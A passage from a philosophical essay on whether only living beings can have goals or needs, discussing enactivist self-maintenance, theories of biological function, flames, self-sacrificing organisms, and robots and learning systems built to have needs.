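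So it is hard to see how a system for which nothing yet matters could make things matter by describing itself. When the welding station breaks, the robot can infer that it won't finish the doors. Botelho and colleagues say that the robot values this situation negatively, but it could make the same inference if it were indifferent. Adopting the goal could make a difference, because a robot that had adopted it might look for another welding station. Its goal would then consist in what it is disposed to do, which a robot could have without a description of itself.

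Their distinction between cold and felt meaning doesn't remove this difficulty. They claim only cold meanings for the program, but even recognition without feeling has to be recognition of something, and it remains unclear what makes the broken station important to the robot. They also say that a program's meanings will be comparable with people's only when the program consciously feels. If the importance comes from feeling, the program doesn't have it yet, and if it comes from goals, the program must actually have goals, not merely believe that it does.

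Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that no test could settle the matter at present. They discuss a robot built by Gold and Scassellati that learned to recognise its own moving parts in a mirror. They say one might credit the robot with some self-awareness, but only because one knows that nobody programmed the response directly. They would like tests that don't depend on knowing how someone wrote the program. Until such tests exist, they say, the cases for and against programs having their own meanings can only be "argumentative".

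### Establishing a norm and following one

Barandiaran and Egbert offer an enactivist account of what the welding robot lacks. They distinguish establishing a norm from following one, where a norm is a standard by which things go well or badly. The terms go back to the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem. A coffee machine may follow a norm, but its designer or user has established it. Barandiaran and Egbert argue that an organism establishes its own norms through its metabolism, and they use a computer model of a very simple cell to make this idea precise.

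The model treats all the chemicals of the cell's metabolism as one substance, A, which turns food, F, into more of itself. Some of it turns back into food, and some decays into waste. With the values that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the amount of A changes at this rate:

rate of change of A = 0.5 × F × A² − 0.075 × A³ − A

The first term is the production of new A, the second is the reverse reaction, and the third is decay. Suppose F stays at 1.4. If the cell has 2 units of A, the rate is 2.8 − 0.6 − 2 = 0.2, so A increases until it settles at about 7.6. If the cell has only 1.5 units, the rate is about −0.2, and A falls to zero. The dividing line is about 1.8 units. If F stays below about 1.1, A falls to zero whatever the starting amount.

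These results divide the possible states of a living cell into regions.

- In the viable region, the cell will survive if the supply of food stays as it is.
- In the precarious region, it is still alive but will die unless the supply increases.
- In the terminal region, it is still alive but nothing can save it, for example because food can't pass through its membrane fast enough.

For each state in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert work out the slowest steady increase in food that would save the cell. A slow increase is enough for a cell with plenty of A left, but a cell that has nearly run out needs a fast one. They call the set of these increases the "normative field". It makes Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity more precise, because he had said that a cell must respond when it is "sufficiently close" to its limit but had not specified how close.

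They then let the cell swim. It keeps going when the food around it increases and changes direction at random when the food decreases, roughly as *E. coli* does, and it sometimes misjudges the change. The cell follows its norm when its behaviour tends to change the food supply in the direction it needs. Survival doesn't depend only on following the norm. In one run, the cell twice broke the norm by going the wrong way and still survived. In another, it started too far from the food and died, although by then it was moving in the right direction and so following the norm.

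This lets Barandiaran and Egbert describe mistakes without mentioning anyone's purposes. Whether the drinks machine makes a mistake depends on whether its owner is in Panama, but a real cell's swimming the wrong way would depend on the rates of its own reactions, which an observer can't change by taking a different view of the cell. If the model is roughly right about real cells, Botelho and colleagues can't say that everything about how well a bacterium is doing depends on the observer's interpretation.

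However, the model only shows what the cell needs in order to survive, just as one could calculate how much rain a pond needs to avoid drying up. Barandiaran and Egbert connect survival with norms through Kant's idea that norms are conditions that make something possible. For example, people can communicate only if they mostly tell the truth. But a critic can agree about what makes the cell's existence possible and still ask why its existence should be the standard. Jonas faced the same question, which the equation doesn't answer.

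Barandiaran and Egbert also admit that their cell follows its norm "blindly". The norm depends on how much A the cell has left, but the swimming responds only to the food outside. The cell still does the right thing because, in the model, more food is always good for it. They suggest that real agency may require the metabolism to influence behaviour directly, as it does in cells that Egbert had modelled earlier with Barandiaran and Di Paolo. Even then, they say, the norm would cause nothing, because it only describes what would happen to the cell under different conditions.

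Nobody set the cell's limit, but the cell doesn't know about it. The welding robot can describe what it needs to finish a door, but the factory gave it the need to finish doors. An enactivist would say that knowing about a standard can't create it. Botelho and colleagues might reply that if a cell recognises nothing, then nothing matters to it, even if someone else can calculate precisely what it needs.

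A machine could in principle have both. Botelho and colleagues plan to let the observer monitor the system's internal state and to include lasting goals such as staying alive. In a program on an ordinary computer, staying alive would be another goal the programmer chose. In a machine that really fell apart unless it acted, the observer could discover a need that existed before anyone described it.

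## Goals that do not serve survival, and lifeless things that maintain themselves

In their model, Barandiaran and Egbert judge a cell by whether it will go on living. But some living things do what kills them, and others spend their lives on something besides their own survival. If they have goals, those goals can't all come from the need to stay alive. Lifeless things that maintain themselves are also a problem for the argument from survival. A candle flame keeps itself going, for example, but hardly anyone thinks it has goals.

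### Living things that act against their own survival

A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, typically copies itself inside a bacterium, which then bursts and releases the copies. In "abortive infection", the infected bacterium dies without releasing new phages. *Bacterial defense mechanisms against bacteriophages*, a 2026 review, describes this as sacrificing infected cells to protect the population around them. Some bacteria, for example, carry a toxin and its antidote. When a phage gets in, the antidote breaks down and the toxin stops the cell from making proteins.

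*Prophages encode phage-defense systems with cognate self-immunity* reports an experiment with BstA, a protein that defends *Salmonella* against phages. The experimenters infected most of the cells in cultures with and without working BstA. About 1 to 2 per cent of the cells survived, whether or not they had working BstA. But the phages multiplied more than a hundredfold in the cells without it and failed to multiply in the cells with it. BstA did not help the infected cells survive, but it would have protected any healthy neighbours.

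"Sacrifice" is slightly misleading, because nearly all the infected cells were going to die anyway. They were already in what Barandiaran and Egbert call the terminal region, and BstA changed only how their deaths affected other cells. Some microbiologists also doubt that bacteria kill themselves to protect their neighbours. Fernández-García and Wood (2023), in *Phage-Defense Systems Are Unlikely to Cause Cell Suicide*, argue that these defences instead slow the cell's metabolism, which makes phages multiply less. That may be true of many defences, but BstA didn't save the infected cells in this experiment, whatever it does to metabolism.

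The neighbours that benefit are usually close relatives. *Phage “delay” towards enhancing bacterial escape from biofilms* points out that natural selection would not favour such a defence in a lone bacterium, whereas in a small colony the adjacent cells are clones. The gene for BstA belongs to a dormant virus in the bacterium's DNA, so the defence also protects the copies of that virus in the neighbours.

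Animals provide more familiar cases. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her body. Workers rarely have offspring, but her attack helps protect the colony and its queen, who is usually her mother. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way to the spawning grounds, live on their bodies' reserves, spawn, and die soon afterwards, before their offspring hatch.

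In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in Northern Ireland. One of their demands was the right to wear their own clothes. They may have hoped to help other prisoners or their political cause, but nobody needed those clothes to survive. This is the clearest of the four cases because the prisoners plainly had goals, while one can doubt that a bacterium or a salmon has any.

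None of these cases refutes the necessity claim, which is that only a being that must act to stay in existence can have goals of its own. A hunger striker meets that condition, since refusing food kills him, and he still meets it when some of his goals don't serve his survival.

The cases do weaken the reason for believing the necessity claim. Jonas, and later Weber and Varela, traced what is good or bad for an organism to its own continuation. If the hunger striker's goal has another source, a defender of the claim must explain why that source couldn't also give goals to something that doesn't have to keep itself alive.

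### Functions from past selection

Natural selection is one candidate for the other source. Dennett used it to argue that human goals come from the goals of genes, but the philosopher Ruth Millikan uses it to explain what a purpose is. Her paper *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) says that a thing has a "proper function" if, roughly, it meets one of these conditions.

1. It is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and it exists partly because they did it. The heart's function of pumping blood is of this kind.
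2. Something else whose function is to get a job done produced it as a means of doing that job. Millikan calls this a "derived" proper function.

The selected-effects account allows for failure, since it holds that a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. It also covers words, customs and tools.

This account explains self-sacrifice, because selection favours whatever leads to more copies of a gene, even if the individual dies. BstA has the function of stopping phages if earlier copies stopped them and thereby helped relatives that carried the gene survive. The same reasoning applies to the bee's sting and the salmon's spawning.

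The second condition is needed to account for the hunger striker's goal, because starving over prison clothes did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. Millikan holds that a conscious intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, so the function of the prisoner's intention is, as intuition suggests, to win the right to his own clothes. But people presumably have the capacity to form intentions because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so one could also say that the capacity malfunctions when it leads someone to starve.

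A proper function is also not the same as a goal. A word can have a proper function, but nothing matters to the word. In a later essay, *Biofunctions*, Millikan explains that she chose "proper" for its Latin sense of "one's own", not as a term of evaluation. A trait's function therefore needn't be good for anyone. The concept of proper function makes it easy to say what BstA is for, but leaves open whether anything matters to the cell.

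If goals do consist of proper functions arranged in the right way, the necessity claim is doubtful. Millikan's definition of a proper function requires a history of copying or production, but something can have that history without needing to do anything to survive, as a screwdriver in a drawer does.

### Functions from present organisation

The organisational account bases functions on what keeps a system going now. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object that the selected-effects account makes a trait's function depend only on its past, so we learn nothing from the function about what the trait now does for the organism. They start instead from systems whose activity helps maintain the conditions that the activity needs. The goals of such a system are the states in which it can continue to exist. A trait has a function if three further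 conditions hold.

1. The trait helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system makes different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen meets the first, but the body doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but say it has no function. An organ that no longer does what selection favoured it for keeps its function on the selected-effects account but loses it on the organisational one.

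The accounts treat BstA very differently. In an infected cell it fails the first condition, because it doesn't help maintain the cell. Mossio and colleagues similarly accept that reproductive organs have no function for the individual animal. They suggest that such traits have functions in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a line of descent, which produces individuals and depends on them to continue. On that view, BstA could have a function in a colony.

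Suppose a phage infects a *Salmonella* cell that is alone in a drop of water. On the selected-effects account, the cell's BstA protein still has the function of stopping the phage from spreading, even though there are no other cells to protect. On the organisational account, it has no function, unless the lone cell still counts as part of some larger system. Either answer is acceptable for a protein's function. But if the organisational account is also to explain goals, the goal that BstA serves would have to belong to the colony. A colony would then have to be able to have something at stake, which is much like Stafford Beer's suggestion that universities are alive.

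Craig Delancey proposed avoiding such larger systems by defining two kinds of function, one for traits that sustain an individual and another for traits that help produce a new one. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reply that one definition is enough, because systems that span generations maintain their organisation in the same sense that individuals do. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, sides with Delancey, arguing that the organisational account can't give a function to apoptosis, in which a cell of a larger organism destroys itself, as cells between the fingers do before birth.

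Holt also makes a more basic objection to a related theory by the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. She argues that it treats persistence as the only good and the only goal of living systems, and that this is a value judgement. For example, biologists can find out what keeps a salmon alive and what helps it to spawn, but these facts don't show that staying alive is its goal and spawning isn't. Assigning the goal to the whole line of descent doesn't answer the objection, since one can still ask why the line's persistence should be the standard.

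### A lion without ancestors

The accounts disagree most sharply about an imaginary lion that forms when molecules in the air come together by chance. It matches a zoo lion molecule for molecule, and its heart pumps blood just as well, but it has no ancestors.

On the selected-effects account, the new lion's heart has no function. Millikan accepts a similar conclusion about a duplicate of a person. She knows that many people find this absurd, and compares the duplicate to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She says that in the real world nothing so complex exists without the right history, so people can safely infer a thing's purposes from how it works now.

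Mark Bickhard, who developed an early version of the organisational account, uses the lion example against Millikan. In *The interactivist model* (2009), he argues that the two lions behave identically, so a function that only one of them has makes no difference to what either does. A supporter of Millikan can reply that some real distinctions depend on history alone. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even though it buys the same groceries as a genuine one.

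That is a reasonable defence of a historical theory of functions, but it is much less convincing about goals. The new lion would be as hungry as the zoo lion and would starve as quickly. If meat matters to one, it is hard to believe it doesn't matter to the other. The organisational account gives the right result here, because the new lion's heart sustains the body that sustains it from its first beat. But this doesn't show that metabolism is the source of the lion's goals, since the two lions also have identical brains and the source might lie there.

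The organisational account can't ignore history entirely either. If the duplicate were a salmon about to spawn, its eggs would do nothing to keep it alive, and it would belong to no line of descent, so the eggs' function would have to come from offspring that don't yet exist.

### Habits and ways of life

Enactivists themselves looked beyond metabolism, because staying alive explains little of what people care about. In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran extend the idea of self-maintenance to habits and the networks they form.

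In a habit, what someone perceives guides her movements, and her movements change what she perceives next. A guitarist hears that a note is flat and presses the string differently. Playing strengthens the connections in her brain and body that make playing possible, and the skill fades if she stops, so the habit is precarious, somewhat as a cell is. Habits also support one another. Regular practice prepares her for concerts, and concerts give her a reason to practise. Together, such habits can form a sensorimotor identity, roughly a way of life that keeps itself going. Her actions can then go well or badly for that way of life as well as for her body.

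A selected-effects theorist might instead say that the guitarist kept the movements that worked and dropped the rest. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses Justin Garson's proposal that things can gain new functions when some of them persist and others don't, even if nothing copies them. Garson's proposal explains the habit by the history that led her to keep it, whereas enactivists explain it by how it sustains itself now.

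Under the extension, the organism's survival is no longer the only source of goals. Smoking is also a habit that strengthens itself, and it kills people. Something still has to keep itself going, as in the original idea, but it may be a habit or a way of life instead of a body. This is a large concession, because Jonas could say that an organism has everything to lose if it stops its activity, while a woman who gives up the guitar still exists.

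It is also unclear why a habit's continuation should be good for anyone. If someone has tried for years to stop biting her nails, the habit sustains itself, but continuing it is not one of her goals. An enactivist can answer that nail-biting conflicts with the rest of her way of life. This is plausible, but it implies that whether a habit matters to her depends on how it fits with her other habits and commitments, rather than on its power to sustain itself.

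The hunger striker tests the extension further. His loyalty to a cause may have shaped his life for years, and he may feel that eating would betray it. A theory of identity describes this much better than a theory of metabolism. But his death ends all his habits along with his body, so he can't preserve his way of life by dying for it, even if he stays true to it. An enactivist could reply that his movement survives, but then the theory would again depend on a group whose survival he serves, and people also make sacrifices for causes they know are lost.

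The extension also makes it harder to restrict goals to living beings. The guitarist is alive, but the description of how habits sustain themselves doesn't include metabolism, so it could in principle apply to an artificial agent.

### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame maintains itself in several ways.

1. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick and turns to vapour.
2. The vapour burns, which produces more heat.
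3. The hot gases rise, which carries away waste and draws in fresh oxygen.

A hurricane does something similar on a larger scale. Water evaporates from a warm sea, and when the vapour condenses high in the air it releases heat. The warmed air rises and draws in more moist air below, and the strengthening winds speed up evaporation. Over land the storm loses its supply of warm water and weakens.

Some lifeless things, such as flames, last only as long as they are active. They seem to refute the claim that only living beings must act to stay in existence. A defender of the claim could say that a flame doesn't really "act", but would have to explain the word without assuming that only things with goals act. A flame also has the features that Jonas used to distinguish organisms from machines. It can't rest and still exist, and it keeps its form while matter passes through it.

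The flame even seems to pass Di Paolo and Thompson's test for autonomy, because each process depends on another in the same loop and would soon stop without it. The burning stops if the wax no longer turns to vapour, and if the burning stops, the wax cools and no more vapour forms. Enactivists can still exclude the flame by requiring adaptivity, but they can't exclude it just because it has no need to keep going.

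Mossio and colleagues accept that flames and hurricanes have goals and norms, but deny that their parts have functions. All the chemicals in a flame contribute to a single pattern. They explain the difference with the example of a catalyst that copies itself. As long as the catalyst does nothing else, it has no function. If some of it starts to make molecules that form a membrane, and the membrane keeps raw materials in, the catalyst and the membrane contribute in different ways, so both have functions.

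This partly answers the objection in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) that lifeless processes also have the defining features of autopoiesis. One example is autocatalysis, in which a product speeds up its own production. Nothing would have a function in the simplest autocatalysis, but by the reasoning of Mossio and colleagues the process would still have goals, as a flame does.

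This is hard to accept if "goal" has its ordinary meaning. *Living systems*, an essay on autonomy and enactivism, observes that people don't say a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. Mossio and colleagues mean only that the flame can continue in some states and not in others. In that sense, the sufficiency claim is true of flames, but it doesn't establish whether wax matters to them. If having a goal requires that something matters to the system, the flame is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because it must keep burning to exist but has no goals.

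### Bickhard's distinction

Bickhard tries to distinguish bacteria from flames without saying that bacteria are alive. He first contrasts a flame with an atom. An atom can last for billions of years if nothing disturbs it, but a flame goes out if it is cut off from its surroundings. Bickhard calls a system "self-maintenant" if it needs an exchange with its surroundings and helps keep that exchange going.

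A candle flame can only burn, so it has no alternative when the wax runs out. Bickhard's example of a more capable system is a bacterium in a sugar gradient, which can keep swimming or tumble. He calls such a system "recursively self-maintenant" because it maintains its ability to maintain itself when conditions change. *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, another of Bickhard's papers, gives several requirements for this.

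- The system has at least two ways of maintaining itself, which work under different conditions.
- It can distinguish those conditions.
- It has a mechanism that switches between the activities, and this mechanism lasts longer than each switch.

This is close to adaptivity but easier to satisfy, because Bickhard's bacterium only has to distinguish one kind of surroundings from another, not register its own condition. *E. coli*'s galactose receptor can do that. Bickhard can also explain what goes wrong in the mutants that swim towards galactose but can't use it. Swimming helps a cell maintain itself only if certain conditions hold, which he calls its "dynamic presuppositions", and one of these is false for the mutants.

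The distinction excludes ordinary flames and hurricanes without mentioning cells, descent or any particular material. A flame leans over in a draught and a hurricane weakens over cold water, but neither has a mechanism that detects the change and selects another activity. A forest fire is a slightly harder case because it may burn through the undergrowth and then climb into the treetops, which looks like switching to another supply of fuel. But the wind and the position of the branches determine where it goes, and the fire has no lasting mechanism that selects between the two fuels. In their work on the origin of life, Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi similarly distinguish chemistry that is merely constrained from chemistry that is regulated.

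It is less obvious why switching should make anything matter to a system. If wax doesn't matter to a flame that can only burn, a critic may doubt that adding an alternative would change this. Bickhard's best answer is that a system with alternatives can select the wrong one, a kind of mistake that a flame can't make. This difference is important, but the choice is wrong only because it doesn't help the system continue, and Holt's question about why persistence should be the standard applies here too.

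Some machines also seem to be recursively self-maintenant. In many gas heaters, a pilot flame warms a pair of joined wires, producing an electric current that holds the gas valve open, so the flame helps to maintain its own fuel supply. Suppose an engineer adds a switch, powered by the same current, that changes over to a gas bottle when the pressure in the main pipe drops. Together, the flame, valve and switch now have two ways to keep the flame burning, can distinguish the conditions for each, and can change between them. But few people would say that gas matters to a heater.

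Bickhard could reply that autonomy comes in degrees and that the heater has very little. He could also require a system to make its own switching mechanism, as a bacterium does and the heater doesn't. This would exclude flames, hurricanes and heaters without using the word "living". It would also bring his view closer to that of Mossio and colleagues, who require a system to produce the parts that have functions in it. They say that every known system that maintains itself through different parts that it makes is alive, but they leave open whether a lifeless one is possible.

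## Since 2000: machines built to have needs

Some engineers and scientists have deliberately tried to build machines that have needs, which was not the purpose of the pilot flame and switch that keep a heater burning. If one of them succeeded with a lifeless machine, the exclusivity claim, that only living beings must act to stay in existence, would be false. A candle flame already counts against the claim, but a defender can reply that a flame doesn't really act. That reply would be much harder to make about a robot that goes looking for what it needs.

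### Robots that keep their neurons within limits

People who put on goggles that swap left and right bump into things at first, but many can get around quite well after a few weeks. In Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, first presented in 2000, simulated robots recover from a similar change.

Each robot has light sensors on its left and right and a small network of artificial neurons that steers it. Every neuron has a range of normal activity, and its connections change only when its activity is outside that range. This is similar to Ashby's homeostat, except that the connections change gradually instead of jumping to random values. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to select robots that approached one light after another and also kept their neurons within range, and then he swapped their left and right sensors.

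1. A light on the left now excites the right-hand sensor, so the robot turns away from it.
2. The robot's neurons receive unfamiliar signals, and the activity of some of them leaves its range.
3. Their connections change, and so does the way the robot moves.
4. The changes stop when the neurons are back within range. In these robots that tends to go together with approaching lights, so the robot ends up approaching them again.

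The recovery is impressive because Di Paolo had not selected the robots for coping with swapped sensors. But leaving its range doesn't harm a simulated neuron, whereas a real neuron can die of too much activity. The selection also created the link between light and stability. Di Paolo could have selected robots whose neurons stayed within range in the dark, and they would presumably have learned to flee the light again. Di Paolo himself argued in *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003) that adapting in this way doesn't make a robot care about what it does, and suggested that engineers try to build robots with habits that sustain themselves.

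Stability inside a network doesn't guarantee that the behaviour it controls will succeed, either. Stolting and Beer (2025), in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, point out that real neurons also adjust themselves to keep their average activity moderate, but a circuit usually has to meet stricter requirements. In a walking circuit, every neuron could have a normal average while the legs moved in the wrong order. Something has to link the neurons' stability to successful behaviour. Natural selection presumably did this for animals, as Di Paolo's artificial selection did for his robots.

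The experiments in *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) stimulated networks of living neurons on a chip and networks of simulated neurons. When a network could stop the stimulation by acting, it learned the action. When it couldn't, it weakened the connections from the stimulated neurons, which reduced their effect on the rest. The paper interprets the neurons whose input the network can control as its "self" and the others as "non-self". That is a bold interpretation, since neither network needs to avoid the stimulation to survive. The more useful result is that the simulated network behaved like the living one, so avoiding a stimulus is no evidence of metabolism.

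### Reward as a return to a set point

Programs that learn from rewards usually receive them as numbers from a programmer, and the same event earns the same number every time. Food isn't like that for an animal. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin took this into account in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014). They define reward by what an event does to the body's internal state:

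reward = distance from the set point before the event − distance from the set point after it

Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20.

- At a level of 60, the distance is 40. The meal raises the level to 80, so the distance falls to 20, and the reward is 40 − 20 = +20.
- At a level of 95, the distance is 5. The meal raises the level to 115, so the distance grows to 15, and the reward is 5 − 15 = −10.

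In this simple version, the reward for the meal would also be +20 at a level of 40, although a hungrier animal should value the meal more. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula can raise the distances to a power. With squared distances, the reward is 40² − 20² = 1,200 at a level of 60, and 60² − 40² = 2,000 at a level of 40.

If an agent simply adds up its rewards, the total is its distance from the set point at the start minus its distance at the end. An agent that almost starves all day and eats in the evening then scores as well as one that eats in the morning. Reinforcement learning usually prevents this by discounting later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, a reward of 40 is worth 40 now but only 36 one step later. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, collecting the most reward is the same as staying as close to the set point as possible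 over time. The agent can't gain by starving itself to enjoy the recovery, because the earlier loss counts for more than the later reward.

This is a good account of how a need could shape what an agent learns, but it doesn't show that an agent built on the formula has a need. The program would run the same way if the programmer had called the number "blueness" instead of "energy". If he moved the set point to 50, the meal that earned +20 at a level of 60 would earn −20, and the agent would learn to avoid food without being harmed.

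Set points in animals can move too. A fever raises the body's set point for temperature. But if body temperature rises too far, the person dies, whatever the new set point is, because heat damages proteins. An engineer could give a machine something similar by letting "energy" stand for the charge in the battery that runs the program. A set point near zero would then be bad because the program would stop, and not just because the programmer had decided it was bad.

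### A computer that has to find its own energy

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a computer of this kind could meet the enactivists' own conditions for autonomy. They use the Turing machine, the simple device with which the mathematician Alan Turing analysed computation. Following fixed rules, its head reads a symbol on a tape, may erase or replace it, and moves along the tape.

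To show that a Turing machine can be operationally closed, Villalobos and Dewhurst compare it to a thermostat. If the temperature sensor is in one house and the radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator doesn't affect the sensor. If both are in the same house, they form a loop: the radiator warms the air around the sensor, and the sensor switches the radiator on or off. A Turing machine forms such a loop with its tape, because what it writes and where it moves affect what it will read. It would not form a loop if it read from one tape and wrote on another.

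This is a weaker kind of closure than Di Paolo and Thompson require. In their test, each process must stop without support from the others, but a sensor keeps measuring the temperature when the radiator breaks down. Villalobos and Dewhurst have some justification for using the weaker kind, since Thompson had described the nervous system as autonomous on the grounds that movement and sensation form a loop.

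Enactivists also say that an autonomous system determines its own responses instead of obeying instructions from outside. Villalobos and Dewhurst reply that a Turing machine does this too. A "0" on the tape may cause one machine to write a "1" and another to move on, depending on how each is built. In the same way, the touch of a finger changes a phone's screen but does nothing to a marble table. Villalobos and Dewhurst are right, but they take this idea from Maturana, who thought it was true of every physical system, even a tape recorder. If so, determining its own responses doesn't distinguish an autonomous system from any other.

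Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a Turing machine that moves around, runs on chemical energy, and computes where to find more of it. Its computing and its energy supply depend on each other. They claim only that such a machine would have some degree of precariousness, or something close to it.

A vacuum robot that drives to its charging station already works like this, so anyone who accepts that example should probably accept the vacuum robot too. An enactivist could again object that a flat battery stops the robot's computing but leaves the robot intact, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down.

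Whether the vacuum robot has to act to stay in existence therefore depends on whether "the robot" means the appliance or the computation running on it. The appliance doesn't have to act, but the computation does, so on the second reading the exclusivity claim is false. That reading is less strange than it sounds, because people say that a flame has ceased to exist when it goes out, even though the candle is still there. But once the owner recharges the robot, the computation can resume with its map of the flat intact, so even the computation seems to lose little.

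### Robots that eat and robots that can be hurt

Some robots get their electricity from food. *EcoBot-II* (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, 2005) describes one that carries microbial fuel cells, small chambers of bacteria that break down food and pass electrons to an electrode. The engineers fed it dead flies. The current was so weak that the robot had to store up charge for some time before it could move a little way towards a light and radio out a temperature reading. A successor, EcoBot-III, could also take in food and get rid of waste by itself.

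The EcoBots have to eat to keep moving, but they don't show that a lifeless thing can have a metabolism, because living bacteria do the digesting. The subtitle of the 2005 article accordingly describes the robot as an artificial agent with a "natural metabolism". The food maintains only the bacteria, not the robot's frame, wheels or circuits. If the flies run out, the bacteria starve and the robot stops, but an engineer can restart it with fresh bacteria.

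In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose putting more of the machine at risk by building robots out of soft materials full of sensors. Engineers usually try to make robots tough, but a steel arm provides very little information about what is happening to it until it breaks. A soft skin can stretch, tear and overheat, and its sensors can detect this early enough for the robot to respond. Man and Damasio suggest that a robot that regulated its own condition in this way could have its own goals and something equivalent to feelings.

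Softness has an advantage over a number in a program because the damage is real. But a sofa cushion can also tear, so vulnerability isn't enough. Whatever else is needed has to come from the sensors and the robot's responses, and a critic could say that the designer decided what those responses should achieve. *Glamour muscles* (2023) raises a similar doubt about robot bodies in general. A robot that learns by acting on the world seems more open-ended than a program that learns from stored data, because nobody has to collect the data beforehand. But if success still means matching given inputs to given outputs, a program with enough data could learn the same thing, and the body hasn't made the robot a different kind of machine.

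Man, Damasio and Neven later tried out vulnerability in software. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example. The digits it was shown could therefore make it better or worse at learning. In some tests the correct labels changed over time, so that pictures once labelled 3 might later be labelled 8. The vulnerable networks adapted to this better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. They also did better when the speed of change varied.

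So putting a network's own functioning at stake can be useful. It's less clear that the network needs anything. Anyone with access to the program can reset its learning rate, and its stored connections don't decay when the rate is badly set. An engineer might get some of the same benefit from a rule that raised the learning rate after repeated mistakes, and few people would call that rule a need.

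Some engineers have instead built robots that take in new parts. *Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, describes robots made of magnetic bars that can lengthen, shorten and attach to one another. A robot can grow by picking up more bars. One shaped like a pyramid added a bar, used it as a walking stick, and moved downhill about two thirds faster. Jonas would not have called this metabolism, because the bars are made in a workshop and come complete with motors and batteries. The robots also don't have to grow, since one that picks up no bars stays as it is.

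### Nave on why a machine is not an organism

The philosopher Kathryn Nave would not count any of these machines as having needs in the way an organism does. Her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) examines the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston proposes, roughly, that a living system survives by keeping to its most likely pattern of activity. A fish spends nearly all its time in water, so a fish on a riverbank is in an unlikely state, and its flapping helps return it to a likely one. New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* places the principle in the cybernetic tradition, which explains both guided missiles and animals by the feedback that keeps them stable against outside disturbances.

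Nave objects that an organism's main problem is its own instability, not outside disturbance. Even in perfectly calm surroundings, it would fall apart if it stopped rebuilding its parts. In a car engine, the cylinder directs the force of the burning petrol, but the burning petrol doesn't make the cylinder. In an organism, as Nave writes in her introduction, the structures that direct the flow of energy are "themselves reciprocally dependent on those flows". By this standard, giving a machine a battery isn't enough, even if its program makes charging a high priority, and neither is giving it a soft skin made in a factory.

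In an interview on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave explains why she thinks engineers could hardly meet the standard. They usually build one part of a machine, set it aside, and build the next. They can't do this if each part lasts only as long as the others sustain it. She concludes that building an organism is "almost impossible", and that one can only start with a protocell, a simple forerunner of the cell, and wait billions of years.

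This is a serious practical difficulty, but there may be ways around it. Biologists can freeze embryos and thaw them years later, and they can freeze-dry the molecules that cells use to make proteins, then get them working again by adding water. An engineer might also choose parts that take a month to decay, leaving a month to assemble them. If Nave is right that only evolution can produce such a system, the exclusivity claim is safer in practice, but that doesn't prove it impossible for a lifeless thing to have a need.

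Her standard is also higher than the exclusivity claim requires. Engineers already make electronic circuits that dissolve in water. A robot with such circuits, left outdoors in a wet climate, would have to find shelter or mend its casing before the circuits dissolved. It would need to act to stay in existence there, without making any of its own parts. A defender could answer that the robot would be safe if it were kept somewhere dry. The robot of fast-corroding metal imagined earlier would not be safe even there, and it seems quite possible to build. If it is possible, the exclusivity claim as it stands is false, and its defenders would do better to say that only living beings produce themselves. They would then also have to change the necessity claim to say that goals require self-production. That is a stronger claim than that goals require a struggle to survive, and it needs its own argument.

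*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, treats goals as temporary attractors in an agent's sensing and moving, in line with enactivist work on self-sustaining habits. It would be easier to give a robot such goals than a metabolism, though the robot would still need a way of acting that could break down. There is even disagreement about whether purposes are real. According to *Beyond Control* (2026), some see purposiveness as the core of enactivism, while others see it as a "pre-scientific crutch" that the mathematics of dynamical systems will replace. The second group would see little point in asking whether a robot's need was genuine, because they would not consider a bacterium's need genuine either.

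### Albantakis's evolved agents

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) asks whether there is anything in the machine that a goal could belong to. Her animats are simulated creatures in a small world where blocks fall one at a time, drifting to the left or right. An animat should catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, each of which is either on or off.

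Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, starting with brains that had no connections. Thirteen produced animats that never made a mistake. Albantakis compares two of the successful brains. In one, signals run only from the sensors through the inner elements to the motors. In the other, two inner elements also affect each other. Both brains do the task perfectly, so they can't be told apart by their behaviour or their success under selection.

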